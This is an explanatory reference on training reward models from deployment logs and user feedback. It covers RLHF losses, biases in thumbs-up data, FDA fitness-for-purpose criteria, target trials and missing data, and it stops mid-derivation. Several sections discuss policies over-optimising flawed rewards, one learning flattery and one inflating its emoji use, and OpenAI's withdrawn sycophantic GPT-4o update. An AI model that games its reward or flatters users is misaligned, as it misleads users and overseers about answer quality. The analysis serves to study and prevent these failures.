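# Using deployment logs and user feedback to train reward models: biases, fitness for purpose and documented failures

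## How interaction logs become training data for a reward model

Companies that run AI assistants keep deployment logs, which record what people asked, what the assistant answered and, where the product lets people show it, how they reacted. Companies create most of these logs to measure usage, trace faults or bill customers. Several developers, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, now also use them to produce training rewards, often through a reward model. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which developers use to train the assistant further.

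### From human judgements to a trained assistant

Reward models belong to a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers is better, and RLHF turns judgements of that kind into a training target. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version that much later work follows. Working at OpenAI, they began with GPT-3, a model trained only to continue text, and took three steps:

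1. They trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine machine-written answers, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings.
3. The model then answered prompts from a set of about 31,000 without any human rating. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

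The model under training in the third step is the policy, meaning a rule for choosing an answer to a given prompt. Leaving out some refinements, the training looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward model's score and π₀ the model as it stood before the third step. The second term penalises the policy for drifting away from π₀, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement. A policy trained too hard against it produces answers that score well but are worse, a failure called over-optimisation. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this penalty to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

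In a live product, developers repeat these steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production RLHF as a process in which developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports fifteen successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The reward also usually comes from several sources. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

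### Two ways to fit the score

When the data consist of pairs of answers, developers usually fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of contests. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it from the assumption that each answer has a hidden strength, which one can write as e raised to its score. The probability that a rater chooses answer y_c over answer y_r is then the first answer's share of their combined strength:

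$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the choices that raters made become as probable as possible. For each pair, this amounts to minimising the loss

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the model gives one answer a score of 2 and the other a score of 1. The formula then gives a probability of σ(1), about 73%, that a rater picks the first. The loss is 0.31 if the rater picked the first answer and 1.31 if the rater picked the second. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same figures, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores.

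When the data consist of single answers, each with a yes or no attached, developers use the cross-entropy loss instead. Let s be 1 if the reaction occurred and 0 if it did not, and let p = σ(u(x,y)) be the probability that the model assigns to it:

$$L_{\text{single}} = -\big[\, s \log p + (1-s)\log(1-p) \,\big]$$

A predicted probability p of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the user reacted and 2.30 if not. Over many records, the loss is lowest when p matches how often users react to that sort of prompt and answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta used this loss to train a model to predict whether an answer would receive a heart emoji. Each training example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the answer and the yes/no label.

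Most logs can supply only this second kind of data. A person using an assistant normally gets one answer and may or may not react to it, so the log contains no second answer to compare it with. But ChatGPT has at times shown users two answers and asked them to choose, and a user who asks for a second attempt and keeps it produces something close to a pair.

The single-answer loss doesn't cancel out influences such as the difficulty of the prompt or the generosity of the rater, whereas comparing a pair of answers does, because whatever adds equally to both scores drops out. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative labels varied a great deal between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model could therefore predict the label fairly well by recognising the kind of conversation, without assessing the answer.

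Missing reactions, logged as zeros, are also a problem. A rater who rejects an answer has at least compared it with another. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that a missing reaction carries no such information, since a satisfied reader may do nothing.

### What one log record holds

The table shows an invented log record for an assistant with a thumbs-up button. Real logs differ in format and often lack some of these fields.

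| Field | Invented example | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, with earlier turns | A request to cut a cover letter to 150 words, after two earlier exchanges | Supplies x in the loss |
| Answer | The shortened letter | Supplies y |
| Model version | The name of a dated release | Keeps different models under one product name apart |
| User settings | Language, a scrambled user identifier, a temperature of 0.7 (how much chance enters the choice of words) | Links one person's records and shows how the system produced the answer |
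| Time | 14 March, 21:07:32 | Places the record before or after an update to the product |
| Reaction | Thumbs-up | Supplies the label s |

When a log stores single turns, its conversations are partly reconstructed, using routine fields such as the internet address. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) gathered about a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share them. The server stored each turn as a request, the whole preceding conversation and the reply. To recover conversations from 2.7 million turns, the researchers matched the earlier text, the internet address and the browser details. They had to relax the address rule because some users' addresses changed mid-conversation.

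The other collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, comes from a public demonstration site where users could pick a model and change its settings. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) notes that the released version omits times, user identifiers and the chosen settings, so an analyst cannot adjust for the date or group the records by person. WildChat has these fields, and they matter. In one WildChat sample, weighted towards risky prompts, a fixed version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 8.4% of requests in November 2023 and 25.4% in March 2024. In the same sample, 93% of conversations came from addresses that appeared more than once, so counting each conversation as an independent opinion would exaggerate the precision of any result.

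WildChat timestamps each reply to the second but has no user ratings, so *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of response times, could use it only to check whether users kept chatting.

### Three kinds of feedback, and why anyone recorded them

Explicit feedback is a rating that a user chooses to give, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. It was usually first collected to compare versions of a product. OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns when it tests a candidate model on a small share of users. It later added thumbs data to the training reward for a GPT-4o update, which it withdrew within days. Lambert observes that some applications use such ratings directly for training and others only for evaluation.

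Implicit feedback is user behaviour that a developer treats as a rating. Examples include copying an answer, keeping a suggested code edit and, in one signal that Nie and colleagues tried, sending another message within ten minutes. Product teams log such events to learn which features people use. Han and colleagues trace training on them to recommendation systems, which have long learned from clicks and views. Definitions vary, and Han and colleagues call emoji reactions implicit, although a deliberate reaction is explicit under the definition used here.

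Text feedback is approval, complaint or correction in the user's next message. Services collect it incidentally, not as a rating. To answer the next request, the service must pass the earlier conversation to the model, so a remark such as "that's not what I asked" is logged as part of a prompt.

The purpose for which feedback was collected affects what it can support. In a randomised comparison of two product versions, users' odd habits with the thumbs-up button do little harm, because habits unrelated to the version are spread evenly over both groups and largely cancel. They do not cancel when a reward model is trained to score individual answers.

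### What commissioned annotation controls, and what logs offer instead

The main alternative is commissioned annotation, in which the developer pays people to judge answers and chooses the prompts, the raters and the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers who had tried earlier models in a test interface, so even this classic dataset drew on a log. But they removed near-duplicates, capped each customer at 200 prompts and had contractors write the kinds of prompts that customers rarely sent. They chose about 40 contractors through a screening test, gave them detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Nie and colleagues also filtered pairs by differences in length or emoji count, so that the reward model would not learn to score answers higher for either. They made annotators' preferences their main reward because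 user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering.

This control is expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract at around $500,000, with data arriving in weekly batches over about six weeks and much of the early data unusable. Even with this control, the contractors of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. The raters are also not the people who needed the answer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor who reads only the prompt may misjudge what its author wanted, and Han and colleagues doubt that expert annotators share the priorities of everyday users.

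Logs avoid several of these problems. They contain the tasks that people actually bring to a model, which can differ sharply from what researchers expect. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering, the main tasks in public research datasets, made up only about 18% of their customers' use. Their model beat two versions of GPT-3, each trained on one such dataset, in 78% and 79% of comparisons.

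Logs also record how real users behave. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its coding model on live interactions. They argue that a developer can build a convincing copy of a programmer's computer, but that the programmer is much harder to simulate.

Logs from the current model are also useful because they show the mistakes it makes now. Nie and colleagues trained one model on prompts from recent conversations and another on prompts from conversations with older versions. The model trained on recent prompts did 10.6% better on their measure of how much active users engaged. Cursor can release a retrained model as often as every five hours, a pace that no annotation contract could match. Logs also accumulate through normal use. As Wang and colleagues note, a developer can collect clicks and copies without interrupting anyone,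 so each additional label costs very little.

The results so far give the case some support. In a randomised comparison, Cursor's live training raised the rate at which the model's edits stayed in users' code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. But these measures are closely related to the user reactions that supply the reward, so they show that training changed those reactions and are weaker evidence that the code improved. Jackson and colleagues themselves say that raising the reward makes a better model by definition, provided the reward captures what users want.

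### Three ways a thumbs-up can mislead

That condition can fail even in a large dataset, because more records reduce random error but not systematic error. Three kinds of systematic error recur in work with existing data, and a single thumbs-up button can produce all three.

*Selection bias* arises when the recorded cases differ systematically from the cases one wants to learn about. Nie and colleagues found that users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and saved it for the concrete answer at the end. Wang and colleagues express the general problem as

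$$Y = Y^{*} \cdot T$$

where Y is the recorded reaction, Y* is 1 if the user was satisfied, and T is 1 if the user bothers to act. Imagine 1,000 clarifying questions and 1,000 final answers, with 800 satisfied users in each group. If 1% of the satisfied users press the button after a clarifying question and 10% after a final answer, the log shows 8 presses against 80. A reward model fitted to these labels will rate final answers ten times as likely to please, although users liked both equally. The probability that an answer draws a recorded reaction from the user who sees it is its feedback propensity, and here it differs tenfold for reasons unrelated to quality. At Meta, the models fitted to thumbs-up data did come to favour wordy answers over clarifying questions.

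*Measurement bias* arises when the recorded signal differs systematically from the quality it is meant to measure. The same researchers found that thumbs-ups were concentrated at the ends of conversations, on replies that thanked the user or wished them a good night. A thumbs-up there may well express gratitude for the whole conversation, or mere politeness. This bias would remain even if every user rated every answer, because users would still give farewells the credit due to other answers.

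*Confounding* arises when a third factor affects both which answer a user saw and how the user reacted. Suppose that earlier help has put a user in a good mood. The user writes warmly, the model replies in the same tone, and the user presses thumbs-up because of the earlier help. A reward model trained on this feedback can then learn to favor warm replies, even though the tone did not cause the thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues found some support for both the influence of earlier turns and the copying of tone. Their reward models relied too heavily on signs of satisfaction in earlier turns. Their policy's use of emojis also more than doubled during training, even after they had hidden all emojis from the reward model. They attribute this increase to the policy's tendency to copy the style of the conversation.

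Kireyev gives the standard condition for ruling confounding out. Let A be 1 for a warm answer and 0 for a plain one, let Y(1) and Y(0) be the reactions that the user would have had to each, and let X be everything the analyst can adjust for:

$$\{Y(0),\, Y(1)\} \perp A \mid X$$

The first requirement is that, among records with the same X, the answer a user received is unrelated to how that user would have reacted to either kind of answer. Both kinds must also occur among those records so that the analyst can compare them. No calculation on the log can prove the first requirement, because it concerns influences that X leaves out. If the log includes earlier turns, the analyst can at least compare users whose conversations had gone equally well up to that point. If it kept only the last prompt and its answer, the analyst could not account for the user's mood and would still overestimate the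 effect of the warm tone, however many records the company collected.

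## Stating what the reward should measure and setting the fitness criteria

Whether a log without earlier turns is good enough depends on what the developer wants to learn from it. Medical regulators face the same issue when drug companies submit evidence from health records and insurance claims, which clinics and insurers created to treat patients and pay bills. Regulators call a data source *fit for purpose* if it is relevant and reliable enough for one stated use.

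### How the FDA judges data collected for other reasons

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. The FDA's *Real-World Data* (2024) is non-binding advice for companies that want to support an application with health records or claims. The agency looks for two properties:

- *Relevance* means that the data contain the study's key variables and enough representative patients. The key variables are the exposure (usually the drug a patient took), the outcome, and the covariates, which are other factors that could affect the outcome.
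- *Reliability* covers accuracy, completeness and traceability. Data are traceable if an analyst can find out where each item came from and how it reached the record.

A source can be reliable without being relevant. The FDA gives the example of a database that covers outpatient visits but not hospital admissions. It would generally be unsuitable for studying outcomes that require hospitalization, even if the clinics kept careful records.

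The FDA also says that researchers should settle the question before choosing the data source and study design, because a study built around one source is limited by that source. A team that starts from a log of thumbs-ups faces the same problem. The easiest thing to test with such a log is how well a model predicts thumbs-ups, so the team may build an excellent predictor without deciding whether it wants answers that are correct, quick to use or pleasant to read.

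Two newer guidances keep this framework and add to it. One is the FDA's *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* (2025), which replaced a 2017 text. The FDA now lists timeliness under relevance and warns that records from before a major change in clinical practice may no longer apply. Timeliness matters even more for deployment logs, because AI products change much faster than medical practice.

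The FDA's *M14 General Principles on Planning, Designing, Analyzing, and Reporting of Non-interventional Studies* (2026), from an international council of regulators and drug companies, recommends a feasibility check. Researchers count eligible patients and total outcomes in each candidate data source without comparing outcomes between the treated and untreated groups. A developer can likewise count users, reactions and model versions before looking at which answers score higher on each signal. Otherwise the developer might, even unintentionally, pick the signal that makes its new model look best.

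Traceability requirements have become less strict in one respect. According to *Awash in Data* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, companies making certain device submissions may no longer need to supply source data that identify individual patients. The FDA intends to consider a similar change for drugs. Likewise, a log with scrambled user identifiers can still be traceable if the developer can follow each label back to the event that produced it.

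### Why claims and health records mislead

The FDA explains that insurers collect claims to pay for care, so a claim may misdescribe or omit a patient's disease. Coders at different institutions classify the same case differently, and insurers correct claims for some time after receiving them. Health records reflect each clinic's habits and software, and they usually omit care that a patient received elsewhere.

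Both sources add a record only when a patient has contact with the health system, so they capture heart attacks better than mild symptoms or slowly worsening arthritis. Deployment logs probably have a similar gap. A user who finds an answer useless may complain at once, but one who discovers a subtle error a week later has little reason to go back to the conversation and report it.

The FDA distinguishes two kinds of missing data. The first is information the system was meant to collect but did not, as when a clinic leaves a field blank. The second is information nobody intended to collect, and its absence makes the source less relevant. A thumbs-up lost to a software fault is the first kind. Whether a user's cover letter led to an interview is the second kind, so repairing the logging software would not recover it.

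Researchers also have to link the condition they want to study to the codes in their data. The FDA calls a description of the condition itself a *conceptual definition*, and the rule for finding it in the data an *operational definition*. For anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, the conceptual definition might require a sudden onset, rapid progression and particular signs on the skin and in the breathing or circulation. M14 warns that a single diagnosis code may mean only that a doctor wanted to rule the condition out, and suggests combining evidence, such as an anaphylaxis code and treatment with epinephrine.

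What a reward model should measure can be defined conceptually, as "the answer met the user's need", and operationally, as "the user pressed thumbs-up and did not ask for another attempt". A team must write down both definitions before it can ask how often they disagree.

### Emulating a randomised trial

A complete question needs more than a clear outcome. *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial* (Hernán and Robins, 2016) proposes that researchers describe the randomised experiment they would run if they could, called the target trial. *The Target Trial Framework for Causal Inference From Observational Data* (Hernán, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2025) summarises the method as two steps, specifying the trial's protocol and then trying to emulate it with existing data. If the emulation succeeds, the analysis gives the same result as the trial would have, apart from chance.

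The example in the 2016 paper is a trial of whether hormone therapy after menopause raises the risk of breast cancer within five years. To emulate it with insurance claims, the researchers would

1. select women who meet the trial's entry criteria at a defined starting moment, called time zero;
2. place each woman in the group that matches what she did at that moment, either starting the therapy or not;
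3. adjust for every factor that influenced who started and that also affects the risk of cancer;
4. count only the cancers that doctors diagnose after time zero.

Step 3 replaces random assignment, and it fails if the database lacks the necessary factors. Emulation therefore can't guarantee a correct result, and researchers have tested it by comparing database analyses with randomised trials. It is more dependable at exposing comparisons that no trial could make. For example, some earlier studies compared women who had already been taking hormones for months or years with women who had never taken them. The therapy raised the risk of heart disease soon after women began it, so the long-term users were disproportionately women who had come through that period unharmed. Hernán and Robins think this may partly explain why the studies missed the early danger.

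An analyst can easily make the same mistake with a log. Suppose a developer wants to know whether users like a chatty style, and examines only conversations of at least ten turns. The sample then excludes anyone the style drove away after two turns. A trial couldn't use this entry rule, because nobody knows at time zero how long a conversation will last. Hernán, Sauer and colleagues (2016), in *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries*, attribute errors of this kind to departures from the simple principles that guide randomised experiments.

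Hernán and Robins also describe how doctors who know that a patient takes hormones may look harder for breast cancer, and so diagnose more of it even if the drug has no biological effect. Similarly, an answer in the logs that ends by asking "Was this helpful?" may collect more ratings than an equally good answer that does not.

### A target trial for a reward model

The table compares the hormone trial with a trial for a writing assistant's reward model. The right-hand column is this reference's own design.

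| Component | Hormone therapy trial | Reward model trial |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Women within five years of menopause, with no history of cancer and no hormone therapy in the past two years | Requests to draft or edit text, from any adult user in a given month, whether or not that user has ever left feedback |
| Options compared | No hormone therapy, or oestrogen plus progestin | Two answers that the current policy produced for the same prompt and earlier turns |
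| Assignment | Random; women know which treatment they get | Random, with equal chances; the user sees one answer and does not know about the other |
| Follow-up | From assignment until breast cancer, death, loss of contact or five years | From the moment the answer appears until 24 hours later |
| Outcome | Breast cancer that an oncologist diagnoses within five years | The user's reply after 24 hours, when the developer asks every user whether the answer did what they needed |
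| Effect of interest | The effect of assignment to a treatment, and the effect of keeping to it | The effect of showing the answer, whether or not the user reads all of it |
| Analysis | Compare cancer risks, adjusting for factors linked to dropping out or abandoning the treatment | Fit the reward model to the replies, adjusting for users who don't reply and for users who appear more than once |

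A team could choose differently for each entry in the right-hand column. A delay of 24 hours gives the user time to send the letter or have a colleague read it, but it misses later disappointments. The trial covers only drafting and editing because users can judge for themselves whether a text suits them. They are less able to judge a medical explanation or a legal citation, so the outcome for those should be an expert's check. The developer asks every user so that the result does not depend on which users happen to press feedback buttons.

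The two trials need different amounts of data because thousands of women can take the same pill, but almost every prompt and answer is unique. The trial of answers therefore can't measure the effect of any one answer. A reward model has to pool outcomes from similar prompts and answers, and its scores are least trustworthy for the kinds that are rare in the data.

Medical researchers usually turn to databases because a trial would be unethical, impractical or too slow. But a developer controls its product, so it can often run a small version of the target trial. It can then use the log for its larger volume of data and the small trial to check how far the log can be trusted.

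### The target quantity

The trial lets the team write its goal as a formula. Let Q(y) be 1 if a user would say, 24 hours after seeing answer y, that it did what they needed, and 0 otherwise. The *target quantity*, meaning what the reward model should estimate, is

$$r^{*}(x,y) = \Pr\big(Q(y)=1 \mid x\big)$$

where x is the prompt with its earlier turns and the probability covers all eligible users who might send x. Q(y) describes what would happen if the developer showed y to any of these users, including those who in fact saw something else.

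A log with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons offers a different quantity. Let A be the answer that the user actually saw, let T be 1 if the user left a rating, and let Y be 1 if that rating was a thumbs-up. A model fitted to the rated answers estimates

$$m(x,y) = \Pr\big(Y=1 \mid x,\, A=y,\, T=1\big)$$

Write Q for the reply that a user would give about the answer they really saw. The gap between the two quantities then splits exactly into the three errors that a thumbs-up can produce, with every probability taken for the same x:

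$$
\begin{aligned}
m - r^{*} =\;& \big[\Pr(Y{=}1 \mid A{=}y, T{=}1) - \Pr(Q{=}1 \mid A{=}y, T{=}1)\big] && \text{measurement bias}\\
+\;& \big[\Pr(Q{=}1 \mid A{=}y, T{=}1) - \Pr(Q{=}1 \mid A{=}y)\big] && \text{selection bias}\\
+\;& \big[\Pr(Q{=}1 \mid A{=}y) - \Pr(Q(y){=}1)\big] && \text{confounding}
\end{aligned}
$$

In an invented example, 90% of the users who saw and rated an answer pressed thumbs-up, but only 82% of them would have said a day later that it did what they needed. Among everyone who saw the answer, including those who left no rating, that share is 67%. If the developer had shown it to all eligible users, rather than mainly to those who were already doing well, the share would be 60%. The log therefore overstates the answer's value by 30 percentage points, of which 8 come from measurement, 15 from selection and 7 from confounding.

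A 30-point error need not do any harm if it raises the score of every possible answer to a prompt equally, because the best answer still scores highest and the policy learns to prefer it. The harm comes from errors that differ between answers to the same prompt. If a flattering answer has a true value of 50% but a thumbs-up rate of 95%, and a better answer has a lower thumbs-up rate, the log ranks the flattering answer higher and training will push the policy towards flattery. A team should therefore worry less about whether its signal overstates value overall than about whether it overstates the value of some kinds of answer more than others.

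### Questions to ask of a log

The middle column of the table below summarizes what the FDA asks for in health data. The right-hand column is this report's own adaptation to reward models, for which the FDA has not written criteria.

| Criterion | What the FDA asks of health data | Question to ask of a deployment log |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: exposure | Do the codes identify the specific product? | Does each record contain the exact answer, the model version and the settings? |
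| Relevance: outcome | Does the source capture the outcome, over a long enough period? | Does any signal reflect whether the answer met the need, and does it arrive late enough for the user to know? |
| Relevance: covariates | Does the source contain the factors that affect both treatment and outcome? | Does the log contain the earlier turns and anything else that affected both the answer and the reaction? |
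| Relevance: representative patients | Do enough patients resemble the target population? | Do the users who react, and their prompts, resemble all eligible ones, and how many separate users are there? |
| Relevance: timeliness | Do the data reflect current practice? | Do the records come from the current model, interface and user base? |
| Reliability: accuracy | How well do the codes agree with a reference standard, such as expert review of medical records? | How often does the signal agree with users' replies to a direct question, and does the agreement differ between kinds of answer? |
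| Reliability: completeness | What is missing, and why? | Which users, answers and dates have no reactions, and what explains the gaps? |
| Reliability: traceability | Can an analyst follow each value back to its origin? | Can an engineer follow each label back to the user's action, through every filter and conversion? |

LMSYS-Chat-1M, for example, fails the criteria for timeliness and number of separate users because its released version lacks timestamps and user identifiers. It could still be a good source of difficult prompts.

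The table deliberately has no scores or pass mark. The FDA offers no scoring tool in its device guidance either, and considers that whether data are sufficient depends partly on the decision they will support. But it recommends that companies decide in advance how much missing data is unacceptable. A developer who does the same can't quietly relax the standard after seeing a disappointing log.

### Three uses that demand progressively more

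A developer can use the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to find failures, compare model versions or train a policy, and a log that suits one use may be unfit for another. The division into these three uses is again this reference's own, but it follows a principle in M14, where the FDA advises that checks on key variables should match the level of evidence required.

*Finding failures* has the least strict requirements. The FDA accepts that some misclassification may be tolerable in signal detection, the search for early signs that a medicine causes harm. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 answers with a thumbs-down and find a real fault in 300. The other 700 take up their time but don't mislead anyone, because a person examines each case before anyone acts. The log must contain the full prompt and answer, but its users don't have to be representative. However, the developer can't conclude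 that 30% of bad ratings are justified in other products, or that a fault doesn't exist because nobody reported it.

*Comparing model versions* demands that the signal treat both versions alike. Imagine that version A meets the need in 60% of cases and version B in 66%. In both, 10% of satisfied users and 1% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-up. The rates of thumbs-ups per answer are then

$$A:\; 0.60 \times 0.10 + 0.40 \times 0.01 = 6.4\%, \qquad B:\; 0.66 \times 0.10 + 0.34 \times 0.01 = 6.9\%$$

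The button misses most satisfied users but still ranks the versions correctly. If B wrote more curtly and only 8% of its satisfied users pressed the button, however, B's rate would fall to 5.6% and the worse version would rank higher. Randomly assigning users to versions does not prevent this, because the version itself changes how people use the button. The FDA draws the same distinction for medical outcomes. Errors that are equally common in both groups tend to shrink a real difference, though they may not if they are linked to errors in another variable. Errors that are more common in one group can bias the result in either direction.

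*Serving as the reward in training* places the strictest requirements on the signal. It must rank different answers to the same prompt correctly, and it must do so for each kind of prompt, because the policy learns separately from each. A signal that undervalues short answers to coding questions and overvalues short answers to personal ones might give a fair average for a whole model version, but it would teach the policy the wrong length in both settings. A manager comparing versions can overrule a surprising result, but in training nobody reviews the individual scores, and the algorithm acts on every one. OpenAI's use of thumbs data in product tests was therefore no evidence that the data were fit to serve as a reward in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew.

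### Where the analogy with medicine breaks

M14 notes that billing practices can shape health records, and a clinic that earns more for one diagnosis code has a reason to prefer it. But a drug does not change to exploit errors in those records, such as suspected cancers recorded as confirmed ones. Training, however, makes a policy produce whatever answers the reward model scores highly, including answers that the reward model overrates.

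Suppose a policy can give 100 equally good answers to a prompt, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. An auditor who checks answers at random will find that the reward model is right on average, but a policy that learns to give the highest-scoring answer will give one that the model overrates by about 12.5 points.

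When the answers also differ in quality, the highest scores reflect a mixture of quality and error. If quality varies normally around μ with variance σ_q², and the errors are independent with variance σ_e², the expected error in an answer with score r̂ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,\text{error} \mid \hat r\,] = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,(\hat r-\mu)$$

When the reward model's error and true answer quality have equal variance, half of any apparent gain over the average answer is expected to be error. Real reward models are often worse, because many of their errors follow a pattern, such as scoring long answers too highly, that a policy can learn and repeat on every prompt. The penalty for drifting from the original model limits this problem but does not remove it.

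Medical guidance offers little help here. The FDA's M14 does not cover artificial intelligence or studies based mainly on what people write about their health on websites and in chat rooms. Hernán and Robins say that their account ignores what might happen when a treatment spreads beyond the people studied. That simplification is often reasonable in medicine, but it leaves out the most important effect of a reward model, which the developer builds to change the answers that all users will see.

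The FDA advises researchers to recheck an operational definition when diagnosis or coding practices have changed. Such changes usually come from outside the study and often happen slowly, whereas in reward training the developer causes the change, sometimes several times a day. A team that has shown that its thumbs-up ratings were accurate for last month's answers therefore needs to test them again on the newly trained policy's answers, because the old log does not contain those answers.

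## Finding out which users and answers are missing from the data

The old log is incomplete even for the answers that last month's policy did give. A record reaches the training data only if it gets through five stages, and each can remove some kinds of users or answers more than others. Suppose that an assistant gives a million answers in a week:

1. *Use.* People who don't use the product leave no records, so they are not among the million.
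2. *Permission.* Business customers and people who have opted out of training received 440,000 of the answers. That leaves 560,000.
3. *Deletion.* Users delete 5% of the rest before the developer assembles the dataset, leaving 532,000.
4. *Reaction.* Users rate 2% of these, or 10,640. The rate can be much lower, as with the hearts at Meta, at about 0.1%.
5. *Filtering.* Engineers discard a fifth of the ratings as spam or noise, leaving 8,512.

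Fewer than 1% of the answers remain, and users and engineers picked them, often for reasons connected with how good the answers were. If they had been picked at random, losing the rest would do little harm, since pollsters can describe a whole country from a few thousand people.

### What privacy settings and deletion remove

The table shows how three companies treated conversations with their assistants in the second half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*.

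| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | OpenAI may train on chats unless the user opts out | Google may train on chats while the "Keep activity" setting is on | Anthropic may train on chats if the user allows it |
| Chats that stay out of general training | Temporary Chat | Temporary chats | Incognito chats |
| Work accounts | No training by default | Different terms may apply | No training by default |
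| What a rating changes | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out | Google may use the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats, even with "Keep activity" off | Anthropic keeps the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |

Work accounts are a large gap in the data. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists versions of ChatGPT for companies, universities, healthcare organisations and teachers, and a service for building OpenAI's models into other software. Data from personal accounts would include little of this use, although a policy trained with the resulting reward model may serve the same hospitals and schools. Under the business version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic may train on a conversation if someone rates an answer in it, but the owner of a team account can switch the rating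 buttons off, so whether a company's employees appear in the data can depend on one administrator.

People who have opted out contribute only the conversations they rated (the last row of the table), so including them inflates the reaction rate. Suppose 10,000 answers go to people who share their chats and 10,000 to people who have opted out, and both groups rate 1% of answers. The training data will contain all 10,000 answers from the first group, including 100 with ratings, but only the 100 rated answers from the second. An analyst who pools them will find a reaction rate of about 2%, about twice the real rate. If people who opt out also ask more legal questions, a model trained to predict reactions will predict far too many for legal answers. The analyst can avoid this by storing the user's sharing setting with each record and calculating reaction rates only from people who share all their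 chats.

Anthropic also separates a rated conversation from the user's identity and does not combine it with the user's other chats. This protects users, but it can make it harder to tell whether 500 ratings came from 500 people or from five.

Data-sharing settings also change over time. Loizos (2025), in *Anthropic users face a new choice*, reported that Anthropic had not previously trained on consumer chats and was giving users until 28 September to decide whether to allow it. Few consumer chats with earlier versions of Claude are therefore likely to be available. At OpenAI, opting out affects only new conversations, so a user's older ones can stay in the data. These changes shift the mix of people in the log from month to month, and an analyst may mistake the shift for a change in the model.

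Deletion also removes chats from the data. Anthropic does not train on deleted Claude chats, even if the user had agreed to share them, according to the explainer *Anthropic Privacy Update*. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months by default, and users can delete it sooner. But Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, so the oldest surviving chats are disproportionately ones it selected for review. People may well be quicker to delete conversations about health or money than requests for recipes, but researchers cannot confirm this from the remaining records.

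Published usage statistics may not reveal these gaps. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* describes how people use personal ChatGPT accounts. In notes on an earlier release, OpenAI said the sample excluded deleted content, people who had opted out of training, and people who gave their age as under 18. A ChatGPT training log could match these statistics closely because both omit the same people.

### When the missing value causes the gap

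The statisticians Roderick Little and Donald Rubin classified missing data by what determines whether a value is missing. Let Q be 1 if an answer did what the user needed, and let R be 1 if the user's verdict on it reached the dataset. Let V be the information the developer has for every answer, with or without a verdict, such as the prompt, the answer's text and the date.

- Data are *missing completely at random* if Pr(R=1 | Q, V) is the same for every answer. A software fault that loses every hundredth rating comes close.
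- Data are *missing at random* if Pr(R=1 | Q, V) = Pr(R=1 | V). Users might rate answers about code more often than answers about cooking, while satisfied and dissatisfied users within each subject are equally likely to rate. The name is confusing, because the gaps do follow a pattern. But the developer can see what drives the pattern and compare answers within a subject.
- Data are *missing not at random* if R still depends on Q after taking V into account. The developer then can't treat the ratings within a subject as typical, because satisfaction itself affects who gives one.

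The third kind can reverse a ranking. Suppose that an assistant gives two types of answer 10,000 times each. Type A satisfies 80% of users and type B satisfies 60%, but satisfied users are four times as likely to press thumbs-up for B:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Thumbs-ups | 80 (1% of satisfied users) | 240 (4% of satisfied users) |
| Dissatisfied users | 2,000 | 4,000 |
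| Thumbs-downs | 100 (5% of dissatisfied users) | 200 (5% of dissatisfied users) |
| Positive share of ratings | 44% | 55% |

The worse type wins. To see why, let s be the share of users whom an answer satisfies, a the probability that a satisfied user presses thumbs-up, and b the probability that a dissatisfied user presses thumbs-down. Then

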